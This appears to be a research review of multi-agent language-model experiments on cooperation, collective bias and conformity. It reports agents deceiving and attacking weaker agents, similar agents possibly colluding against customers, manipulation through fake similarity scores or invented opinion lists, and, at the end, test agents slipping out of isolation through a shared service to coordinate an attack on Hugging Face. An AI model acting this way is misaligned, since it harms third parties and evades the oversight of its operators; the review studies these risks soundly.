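In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made every agent in a community share a value and looked for harmful behaviour. They simulated 25 residents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Residents work in factories and need about one unit of resources per day to survive. They can also give resources away, attack each other and send messages. The researchers used text in the prompt to strengthen one of Schwartz's values in all residents or remove it from all of them. The residents had no personas, but they started with slightly different amounts of resources.

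Life in this community is hard from the start. A factory with n workers and capacity C produces

R = C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n−6)))

and the three factories have a combined capacity of 25. If the residents spread out evenly, about eight to a factory, they produce roughly 17 units a day, which isn't enough for 25 people.

When Zhang and colleagues removed benevolence from every agent, the population quickly collapsed. To measure how fragile a community was, they estimated whether it tended to grow or shrink at each population size. Below a certain threshold the population kept shrinking, and above that threshold it moved toward a larger, stable size. The difference between the threshold and the stable size is roughly how many agents a stable community can lose and still recover. This difference was 19 with the values unchanged and 5.4 without benevolence. Removing tradition raised it slightly, to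 21.4, and removing the desire for power lowered it to 11.2.

Some residents deceived each other. In a community without benevolence, one resident picked out a weaker one, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard, and then attacked. The researchers used GPT-5 to label behaviour in the logs, and its labels showed more betrayal and deception in communities where everyone valued power more.

This is evidence that a group can behave harmfully without its members having different values. The residents had the same weights, the same instructions about values, and no assigned personalities. But the researchers had made every resident misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents that are harmless alone become harmful together. Testing that requires knowing what each agent would do alone, as in the tests for collective bias in the naming game.

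Differences in values can still matter. Zhang and colleagues also removed benevolence from 25, 50 or 75 per cent of residents. The community's survival changed abruptly at about 25 per cent, so a minority without benevolence may be enough to endanger everyone. The threshold depends on the model, and a community with plenty of resources might not have one.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents with identical values can also reach a bad outcome without wishing to harm each other. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two copies that reason this way will both defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 2.

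Copies might avoid mutual defection if they took their similarity into account. Suppose that if one agent switches from cooperating to defecting, the other does the same with probability b and otherwise cooperates. Defecting then earns b × 1 + (1−b) × 3, or 3 − 2b, on average. If b is above 1/2, this is less than the 2 points each agent gets when both cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because the agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the other agent to do anything.

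In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that their similarity to the other player was 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and had each model choose ten times at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and its cooperation rose only slowly with similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 7 of 10 choices at 80 per cent similarity, but cooperated less as similarity rose further and eventually stopped.

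The models' written reasoning suggests that they didn't cooperate out of kindness. Another model classified their reasons, and by its classification every model considered it important to get the best result for itself, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't influence. Two copies of it would therefore each end up with 1 point even if they knew they were identical.

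However, similarity scores are easy to misuse. Kundu and colleagues told models that a score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated some of the time when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt named a source for the score, Claude's odd decline disappeared and it cooperated more as the score rose.

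In these tests, the researchers varied the similarity score that an agent read about its counterpart, but the score wasn't based on any real similarity. They also had five of the models play each other with scores based on their actual answers to test questions. When the scores came from questions about morality or personality, players gained about 72 per cent of what full cooperation would have added to their payoffs. When the scores came from a very hard knowledge test, on which the models gave different answers, players gained almost nothing. But when the models judged how similar another model's answers and reasoning were to their own, they gave high ratings even on the knowledge test.

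Kundu and colleagues use "exact copy" to mean something close to an agent with the same setup. An agent in a real market usually can't check whether its counterpart is such a copy. The researchers also found that cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

The experiment measured cooperation, which can be good or bad for people outside the game. For example, if two shops' pricing agents cooperate to keep prices high, customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users, and that someone could manipulate an agent with a made-up similarity score.

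## Naming-game experiments with copies that start identical

The naming game makes it easy to compare what a group does with what its members would do alone. Each agent tries to choose the same word as its partner, and all the words are equally good. An agent's first choice, made before it has played any rounds, shows its own preference. If the group ends up with a different preference, the agents' interaction has produced it.

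### The rules of the game

Researchers have long used the game to study how people come to share conventions, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language-model agents play it as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
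3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory gains a record of the two words and the result. It holds the last five encounters, so older ones drop out.
5. The software picks another pair.

The prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points in a game with one other player. It doesn't mention a population, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group. The software shuffles the list of words at every encounter, so no word can win just by being listed first.

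All agents begin with the same setup and an empty memory. Suppose the words are Q and M. Agent A draws Q and its partner B draws M, while C and D both draw M. Now A remembers choosing Q and seeing M, B remembers the reverse, and C and D each remember a match. The four agents started in the same state and are now in three different states. Random pairing then adds to the differences, because A's next partner may have just succeeded with M or with Q. As in leader election, separate random draws are enough to break the symmetry.

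### A preference that single agents don't show

Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama, with one model per group. Most groups had 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. With every model, groups came to agree on one letter. This took at most about 15 population rounds (a population round has as many encounters as there are agents), except with Llama 2, the oldest model, which was slower. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

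If all letters were equally attractive, each would win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. In some cases, the agents simply liked a letter from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly began with A, and their groups settled on A. The researchers therefore also ran groups with only Q and M, between which single agents showed no statistically significant preference. Ashery and colleagues report these results:

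| Model | Single agents that chose M | Groups that agreed on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

A preference can be real even if it is too small to be significant. In a simple mathematical version of the game, where each agent has a fixed bias, even a small one makes the group settle on the favoured word. But this can't explain the Llama 3 result, where single agents leaned slightly toward Q but all 40 groups chose M. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, since a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The choice of letters also matters, since Llama 3 groups chose X over Y in all 40 runs but F over J in only 24.

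### How memories produce the preference

Ashery and colleagues examined the first three encounters of Llama 3.1 agents to look for the origin of the bias. After one encounter, an agent nearly always repeats a letter that matched and nearly always switches after a mismatch. It does this for both letters, so the average probability of M in the second encounter is 48.7 per cent, not significantly different from 50 per cent.

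In the third encounter, the agent no longer treats the two letters alike. The table compares memories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. If the agent treated the letters alike, the two columns would be the same.

| What the agent remembers | Chooses M | Chooses Q in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Two matches on this letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A mismatch, then a match on this letter | 100% | 99.6% |
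| A match on the other letter, then a partner who chose this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches, the second with a partner who chose this letter | 84.8% | 45.1% |

After two mismatches, an agent that last chose Q and met an M usually switches to M. An agent that last chose M and met a Q is more likely to stay with M. Averaged over all eight memories, the probability of choosing M is 56.3 per cent. Two agents with this probability match on M about 32 per cent of the time and on Q about 19 per cent. Because agents repeat what worked, M spreads, and later agents meet it more often.

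All the agents respond to a given memory in the same way, so no particular member of the group is the source of the bias. Under their shared policy, the agents treat Q and M unequally, but not when their memory is empty. When Ashery and colleagues call individual agents unbiased, they mean before the first encounter. A tester could have found the inequality by giving a single agent invented memories. But to predict the group's choice, the tester would also need to know how often each memory occurs. In the second encounter the average leaned slightly toward Q, yet the groups still settled on M.

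Nobody has explained why Llama 3.1 treats the letters differently. Training it to follow instructions is apparently not the only cause. The researchers also tested a version without this training, using two random strings as words. It had no preference at first, but after one encounter it chose one of the strings 63 per cent of the time on average.

### Could the models have known the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. They point out that the code contains a rule from the classic naming game that makes agents keep only the matching word after a match, which makes further matches more likely. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. They showed 14 models the rules, and most identified a coordination game in which a player should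 repeat a choice that worked. Many also predicted that all players would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked believed it was playing against a single opponent. If agents kept using the first word that worked, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. Knowledge of coordination games also doesn't tell an agent whether to prefer M or Q.

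The complaint about the built-in rule doesn't apply to the later simulations by Flint and colleagues, where a match doesn't delete anything from an agent's memory. The objection about training data is harder to dismiss, because a model's entire policy comes from training, but it applies to treating the agents as stand-ins for people who invent a convention. Even if the models learned how to play from textbooks, the groups of copies still developed a preference that the copies didn't show at the start.

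### Preferences that groups strengthen, create or reverse

Flint and colleagues extended the experiment to many more words and much larger groups. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words from a collection of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they used a shortcut. An encounter between two agents and two words can go four ways, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have

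1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories. For each of these, the researchers put the memory into the prompt and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. Simulated agents then draw their words from this table.

Flint and colleagues checked the shortcut with Phi-4 and a memory of three encounters. They collected 1,000 live answers for each of the 64 possible full memories. The answers differed significantly from the table for four of these memories, and we would expect about three such differences by chance. They also compared simulated and live groups for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results were close.

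In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Some groups strengthened them. Single GPT-4o and Llama agents, for example, leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it more often. Other groups developed a preference that single agents lacked, as with "White" and "African". In a few cases the group reversed the preference. Single GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but their groups mostly agreed on "gay". The simple mathematical version, where an agent's bias doesn't depend on its memory, produces only the strengthening.

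The result also depends on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues call all of these effects collective misalignment, but they don't mean a conflict with human values. They don't claim that either word in a pair is the better outcome. The words refer to nothing in the game, and a model might have other preferences in a real conversation. They also ran a version in which agents exchange short reasons for their choices. Groups again developed preferences that were stronger in larger groups, but it isn't yet clear whether reversals occur there. The experiments show that a group of copies can depart from what its members favour alone, but not how often this would be harmful.

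### Why size matters

The larger the group, the more predictable its choice. Single GPT-4o agents have no preference between "White" and "African". In groups, the chance of agreeing on "African" rises with the number of agents:

| Agents | Groups that agree on "African" | Chance that two such groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

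We calculated the last column from the one before it. Two runs of three agents with different random numbers should produce different winning words almost half the time. With 1,000 agents, changing the random numbers almost never changes the winning word.

In a small group, a few chance picks at the start can decide which word wins. The word that gets ahead soon fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a large group, these chance differences average out. If 24 agents each pick one of two words at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points. Among 10,000 agents, it differs by about half a point. If the agents' responses to their memories favour one word by 2 points, chance can easily hide that bias among 24 agents, but among 10,000 the bias is much larger than the effect of chance.

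For extremely large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the game with an equation that contains no random draws:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents that have memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term counts the agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. Since every agent starts with an empty memory, the equation always has the same starting point and so leads to the same result.

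Agreement on a word is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, either only one of the two words is stable, or both are stable but the population's starting point leads it to one of them. The researchers call the winning word the "strong word".

Above a certain size, any group that reaches agreement agrees on the strong word. This threshold is two agents for Llama with the pair "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations never agree on one word from the pair "old" and "young", or from "less" and "more". With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so the population keeps using both.

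Below the threshold, we can't predict the result from the setup alone, because it also depends on the random draws. Above it, the copies' shared policy determines which word wins. Individual agents still draw at random, and we can't tell which will switch first, but the randomness no longer affects the outcome.

The results of a safety test on a small group may therefore not hold for a large one. Llama groups reverse their members' preference for "straight" only if they have at least six agents, so even repeated tests on groups of five or fewer would miss the reversal.

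### Who meets whom

In these experiments any agent can meet any other. Real agents often talk to only a few others, and this can change the outcome even if the agents and their number stay the same. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the tables of probabilities from the earlier study to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks.

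In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" rather than "he". When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 agents it won every time. All agents in this network had the same number of neighbours, so none had a special position. The reversal grew stronger with population size, so it wasn't due to chance. To predict which word will win in a large population, we need to know the pattern of contacts as well as the shared policy.

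Copies can also remain divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used 16 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three neighbours and ten letters to choose from. In 2,000 tests without memory, the choices were spread almost evenly across the letters. More competing letters survived in networks with tight clusters and long paths between them than in networks with short paths. Longer memories made the clustered networks settle faster, but into separate camps. The agents' choices fit a simple rule of copying what their partners recently chose. Under this rule, neighbours copy each other, and distant agents may never encounter another camp's letter. An outsider who met two agents from different camps might conclude that they had different instructions.

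### Agents that never change their word

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few stubborn agents can overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. With too few of these agents, the population continued to use both letters, but with enough of them, all the other agents switched to their letter.

The number of stubborn agents needed to overturn an agreement depended on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted. Among 48 Llama 3 agents, six could overturn agreement on M, but one was enough for Q. In Claude groups of 24, five agents could overturn agreement on either letter. In Llama 2 groups of 24, overturning M took 16 agents, a majority of the group. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

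Passaro and colleagues found that the threshold also depended on the stubborn agents' positions in the network. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the typical threshold was 16 per cent when these agents were placed at random, 3 per cent when they had the most contacts and 35 per cent when they had the fewest.

The stubborn agents follow a different rule from the rest, so these groups are not homogeneous in policy. A small minority with a different disposition can have a large effect. But Llama 3.1 groups that started from agreement on Q switched to M without any stubborn agents, so a group can abandon a convention without containing a dissenter.

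### Whether a different memory makes a different agent

As with the shoe shop's copies, whether the population is homogeneous depends on whether memory counts as part of the agent. All agents in a naming game have the same policy if memory is excluded, but if it is included, their policies can differ almost as much as possible after a single encounter. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that has just matched on M chooses M again 99 per cent of the time, while one that has just matched on Q chooses M 0.3 per cent of the time.

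When any agent can meet any other, these differences usually disappear. The agents start with empty memories, and once they have agreed for long enough, every memory is full of the same word. Anyone who examines them then will find identical agents with identical memories, and no evidence that the group might have agreed on another word.

If all agents used the same random numbers, their memories would never diverge. They would all choose the same letter in their first encounter, so every pair would match and all memories would stay the same. With Llama 3.1, the letter would be M in about 51 per cent of populations, the same rate as for a single agent. Such a population might still drift toward M eventually, because an agent with two matches on Q occasionally tries M. But most of the bias comes from what agents do after a mismatch, and two agents in the same state can only mismatch if their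 random numbers differ.

The collective bias therefore depends largely on differences in state, but it needs no differences in weights, instructions or persona. If five remembered letters count as a difference in personality, it is a very shallow one, since a single mismatch is usually enough to make an agent switch. An operator couldn't prevent such differences by choosing more similar agents, because the agents are identical before the first encounter.

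## Opinion experiments with copies that have no memory

In the naming game, copies of a model move away from their initial preference because their memories become different. The agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) had no memory, but some groups of copies still ended up on the side they don't favour and stayed there.

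### One list for everyone

A typical group has 50 agents running on one model. Each supports one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At every step, the software picks an agent at random and shows it which opinion each of the other 49 supports. It lists those agents in random order under random two-character names. The chosen agent must reply with the opinion it wants to support. The prompt contains no arguments, no reward for agreement, and no record of the agent's own previous opinion.

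These copies are even more alike than those in the naming game. They have the same setup, and at any moment they are also nearly in the same state. If we asked two at once, the lists they read would differ by at most one opinion, apart from the names and the order. An agent keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so its opinion exists only as a line in the list that the others read.

The researchers measure the balance of opinion with a number m, the share of agents on side A minus the share on side B. The value is 0 when the agents are evenly split, 1 when they are all on side A, and −1 when they are all on side B.

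In one example, agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups always eventually agreed on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some groups shifted to self-identification and others moved further away from it. When 45 started with biological sex classification (m = −0.8), nearly every group ended up choosing it.

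The starting point doesn't always matter. Gemma groups settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" wherever they started, and groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always moved toward gender self-identification.

De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whereas Flint and colleagues compare a group with a single agent before any interaction. De Marzo and colleagues also describe their agents as aligned when tested alone, but they estimate each model's preference from agents that are shown a list of opinions, and an agent that reads that the others are evenly divided is not alone. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that models in a separate experiment compared the lengths of lines correctly every time when tested alone, but began to give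 wrong answers after they read that a group had picked the wrong line.

### When a majority against the bias can last

For almost all models and opinions, the researchers could describe an agent's choice with one formula. The probability that it supports opinion A is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses A or B with equal probability, and at a high β it nearly always joins the larger side. h is the model's own bias, which is positive if the model favours A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so with h = 0.1 it is undecided when 55 per cent of the others support B. The same formula describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every atom tends to point the same way as the rest. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024)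 had already used this correspondence to study whether groups of agents can agree.

We can use the formula to work out where a group will settle. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the next agent's reply is on average 2P − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. When this is higher than m, the replies tend to raise m, and when it is lower, they tend to reduce it. The group settles where the two are equal:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

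Plotted against m, the left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, they cross only once, on the side the model is biased towards. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable majorities, one for each opinion, and the middle one is a tipping point between them.

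As the bias toward A grows, the curve shifts to the left. The stable majority for B and the tipping point approach each other, meet, and disappear. Where they meet, the curve only touches the line, so its slope must be 1. The slope of tanh x is 1 − tanh² x, and at this point the tanh equals m, so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

If we put this m into the equation for where the group settles and solve for h, we get the largest bias at which a majority for B can last:

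h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A lasting majority against the bias is possible if β > 1 and |h| < h_c.

At β = 2, h_c is about 0.27. If a model has h = 0.1 and 96.5 per cent of the group supports B (m = −0.93), the next agent supports A with probability 3.5 per cent. This equals A's current share, so the majority for B persists. The tipping point is near m = −0.2, so a group that starts with more than about 60 per cent for B tends to move toward the 96.5 per cent majority, and otherwise it tends to move toward A. With h = 0.3 and the same 96.5 per cent support for B, the next agent supports A with probability 7.4 per cent. This is more than A's share, so support for A grows until it is nearly unanimous.

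A stronger pull toward the majority can trap a model with a much clearer preference. We calculated what a model looks like exactly at the threshold:

| β | h_c | Share against its bias at which an agent is undecided | Chance of the favoured opinion at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 57% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 63% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 72% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 77% | 99% |

At β = 4, an agent could pick its favoured opinion 98 times out of 100 when the others are evenly divided, yet a group of such agents could still be stuck on the opposite opinion. A tester who showed the agent only evenly divided lists of opinions would see almost nothing wrong.

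No such majority lasts forever. Occasionally, several agents in a row choose the other side by chance, and a long enough run carries the group past the tipping point. But the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. For 50 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1, we estimate that each agent would have thousands of turns before this happens, and that 100 agents would take more than a thousand times longer.

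### How many opinions are affected

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the region where a majority against the bias can last. The share was about 60 per cent for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini, both small commercial models that did little or no reasoning before they answered.

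To test the threshold, the researchers picked 20 pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with about 95 per cent of the agents against the bias. Groups below the threshold tended to stay there, and groups above it returned to the favoured opinion. This confirms that the formula fits, as we would expect, because the agents respond only to the list. Once we know how one agent responds to every possible list, we can predict what the group will do.

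Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 didn't change the estimates much. Five introductions to the list all produced the same S-shaped curve, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the threshold, so the 60 per cent for Gemma is a result for one prompt.

The effect of larger groups is less clear. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed the same or rose slightly and the bias became weaker, so larger groups should get stuck at least as easily. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* found that the pull of the majority decreases in larger groups. If the decrease continues until β falls below 1, very large groups can't get stuck at all. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

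### Stubborn agents whose effect outlasts them

Like Ashery and colleagues, the researchers added stubborn agents, but they later removed them. In one test, 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification joined 50 regular agents. The regular agents adopted that view and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. When the topic was renewable energy, the 50 regular agents returned to supporting it even after 225 stubborn opponents had been added and removed.

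Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. A piece of iron can stay magnetised after someone removes the magnet, and reversing its magnetisation then takes an opposite magnet. By the researchers' formula, if β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes about 15 stubborn agents to turn 50 regular ones against their bias. Once those 15 have left, turning the group back takes about six stubborn agents on the other side.

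De Marzo and colleagues then changed the number of stubborn agents step by step in one direction and back again. With the same number present, groups could hold opposite opinions depending on their history. Part of this difference may arise because the groups had too little time to adjust. They had 50 update steps at each new number, and if each step is one agent's turn, as it is elsewhere in the paper, an agent had only one turn on average. The groups that didn't recover after the stubborn agents left are stronger evidence that a group's history affects its opinion.

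The agents remember nothing, so the only record of the past is the list of current opinions. If an operator replaced that list with an evenly split one, the group should return to its favoured opinion. Replacing the agents with fresh copies wouldn't make a difference, because the new copies would read the same list.

### Where an imbalance could come from

These groups can get stuck without any differences in weights, prompt or memory, and without much randomness, since random choices eventually free them. They must start with a majority against the bias, though, and it is hard for copies to produce one on their own. If they all gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's, most would pick the opinion their model prefers. That majority would go against the bias only if the model prefers one opinion when alone and the other when it sees an evenly divided group.

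Chance can create an imbalance in a small group. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, we calculate that 7 or 8 per cent of groups of 50 agents would end up against their bias if they started from an even split. With 500 agents, fewer than one in 100,000 groups would.

In a large population, the imbalance would more likely come from outside. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, mentions the risk that malicious swarms of AI agents could create an artificial consensus in online media. Such a swarm could be small. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than everyone else can pass for a majority. Someone could even show a single agent an invented list of opinions, without any population behind it.

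An imbalance can also arise because some agents write before others. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents from OpenAI's tests that left each other notes on a public wiki. The agents had no memory of earlier runs, and whoever wrote first often set the wording for those who came later. But their copying followed a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve:

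P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of wording A among the examples an agent sees, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that the agent writes A or B out of habit, even if it sees only the other wording.

A straight line with a slope below 1 crosses the diagonal only once, so under this rule no majority can last against the agents' habits, though it can take a while to fade. For terms the agents invented on the wiki, the two habits added up to 0.09. If each generation of agents saw only what the previous one wrote, half of an initial imbalance would remain after about seven generations. For habits such as capitalisation, where the sum was 0.28, this would take about two generations. Choosing a word for a note differs from choosing a political opinion, but the rule that fits the laboratory groups may not fit agents at work.

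### Agents that see only some of the others

In these experiments, every agent saw the opinions of all the others, but agents in real use often see only a few. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model, to test whether this matters. Each agent read a political post, saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and then decided whether to share it too.

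An agent's response depended on how many accounts it followed as well as the proportion of them that had shared the post. If 2 of 10 had shared it, the agent did so at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini's predictions failed when they applied the response measured for an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. They got accurate predictions by measuring the response separately for each number of contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

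A value of β from a group of 50 may therefore be wrong for an agent that sees only five colleagues. We can't tell from the experiment whether lasting majorities against the bias would be rarer on networks, because its agents could never take back a share. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that for most models, committed agents could overturn a convention more easily on a network than in a population where any two agents could meet.

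### Contested opinions and right answers

These opinions may also have little to do with alignment. The 100 pairs include "liberal" and "conservative", and six are harmless choices like "pizza" and "pasta". The bias h measures only what the model tends to choose, and people disagree about most of the other pairs, so a group that abandons its model's preference hasn't necessarily abandoned human values.

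The 60 per cent figure may also exaggerate the danger, because groups get stuck most easily when the model has only a weak preference. Gemma's preference for renewable energy was strong enough to prevent this. If training gives a model an equally strong aversion to fraud, a majority in favour of fraud might not last either, though this also depends on β. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a more direct test, in which teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did.

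On questions with right answers, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that all the models they tested conformed to the majority to some degree, whether or not their own first answer had been correct. The effect may be small for larger models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion weights followed a wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time when none of their seven peers disagreed with it, and 0.2 per cent when five did. Models with at most 4 billion weights followed it 27.8 per cent of the time when no peer disagreed, and a single dissenting peer did not lower that rate.

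De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in a family usually had the higher β, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. Both results could be right, because a larger model may follow the others more closely on matters of taste and still keep its own answer when it has the facts.

### Groups with arguments and mixed models

The closest thing to a replication is *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. Each group discussed political statements or mathematics problems for eight rounds. The agents exchanged short arguments as well as opinions, with both friendly and unfriendly contacts. Each agent read only the latest messages, so it had no memory of earlier rounds. Unlike the copies in the list experiment, every agent had its own persona or expertise.

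El and colleagues predicted an agent's next opinion with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x combines the pull of its contacts with its own bias. This is the same S-shaped curve, since ½(tanh x + 1) equals 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). For all four models in the main experiment, the pull was strong enough for groups to develop firm majorities, which corresponds to β > 1. So the formula also works when agents give reasons and have different personas. But it still covers only two options, and the researchers leave extending it to more for future work.

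A clear initial majority weakened or changed sides in up to 11 or 12 per cent of groups, depending on the model. On mathematics problems, groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. On political statements, three of the four models tended to drift to the right, even without added stubborn agents. When the researchers repeated a discussion with the same personas, contacts and question, the group often developed differently, so sampling alone could change the outcome.

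Newer models don't seem immune to this pressure. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) assigned opposing stances to ten agents. When the agents received no messages from others, they all kept their assigned stances, whichever of the five tested models they ran on. When they did receive messages, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still remained in two camps, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their stances.

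El and colleagues also tried a mixed group of 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their formula predicted the next opinion with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting no change. They didn't test whether mixing models made it harder for a group to get stuck. Baumann and Starnini expect predictions for a mixed population to need a separate response curve for each model.

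We can get a first idea from the formula. If half the agents run on one model and half on another, the group settles where

m = ½ tanh[β₁(m + h₁)] + ½ tanh[β₂(m + h₂)]

Suppose both models have β = 2, one has a bias of 0.1, and the other has a bias of 0.3 in the same direction. A group made up only of the second model can't get stuck on the side it disfavours. In the mixed group, a majority on that side can last near m = −0.86, which is about 93 per cent of the agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models' biases point in similar directions, so adding a second model may often leave the group with the same favoured side and still able to get stuck on the other.

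## Agents in the Hugging Face attack and other observed populations

Outside experiments, where researchers choose a group's models, prompts and contacts, groups of agents can form without anyone planning them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills found a way to contact each other and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how members of a large population of agents, mostly with the same weights, came to do different jobs.

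### Who used the message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each task is to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some noticed that they could leave messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent used the board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack.

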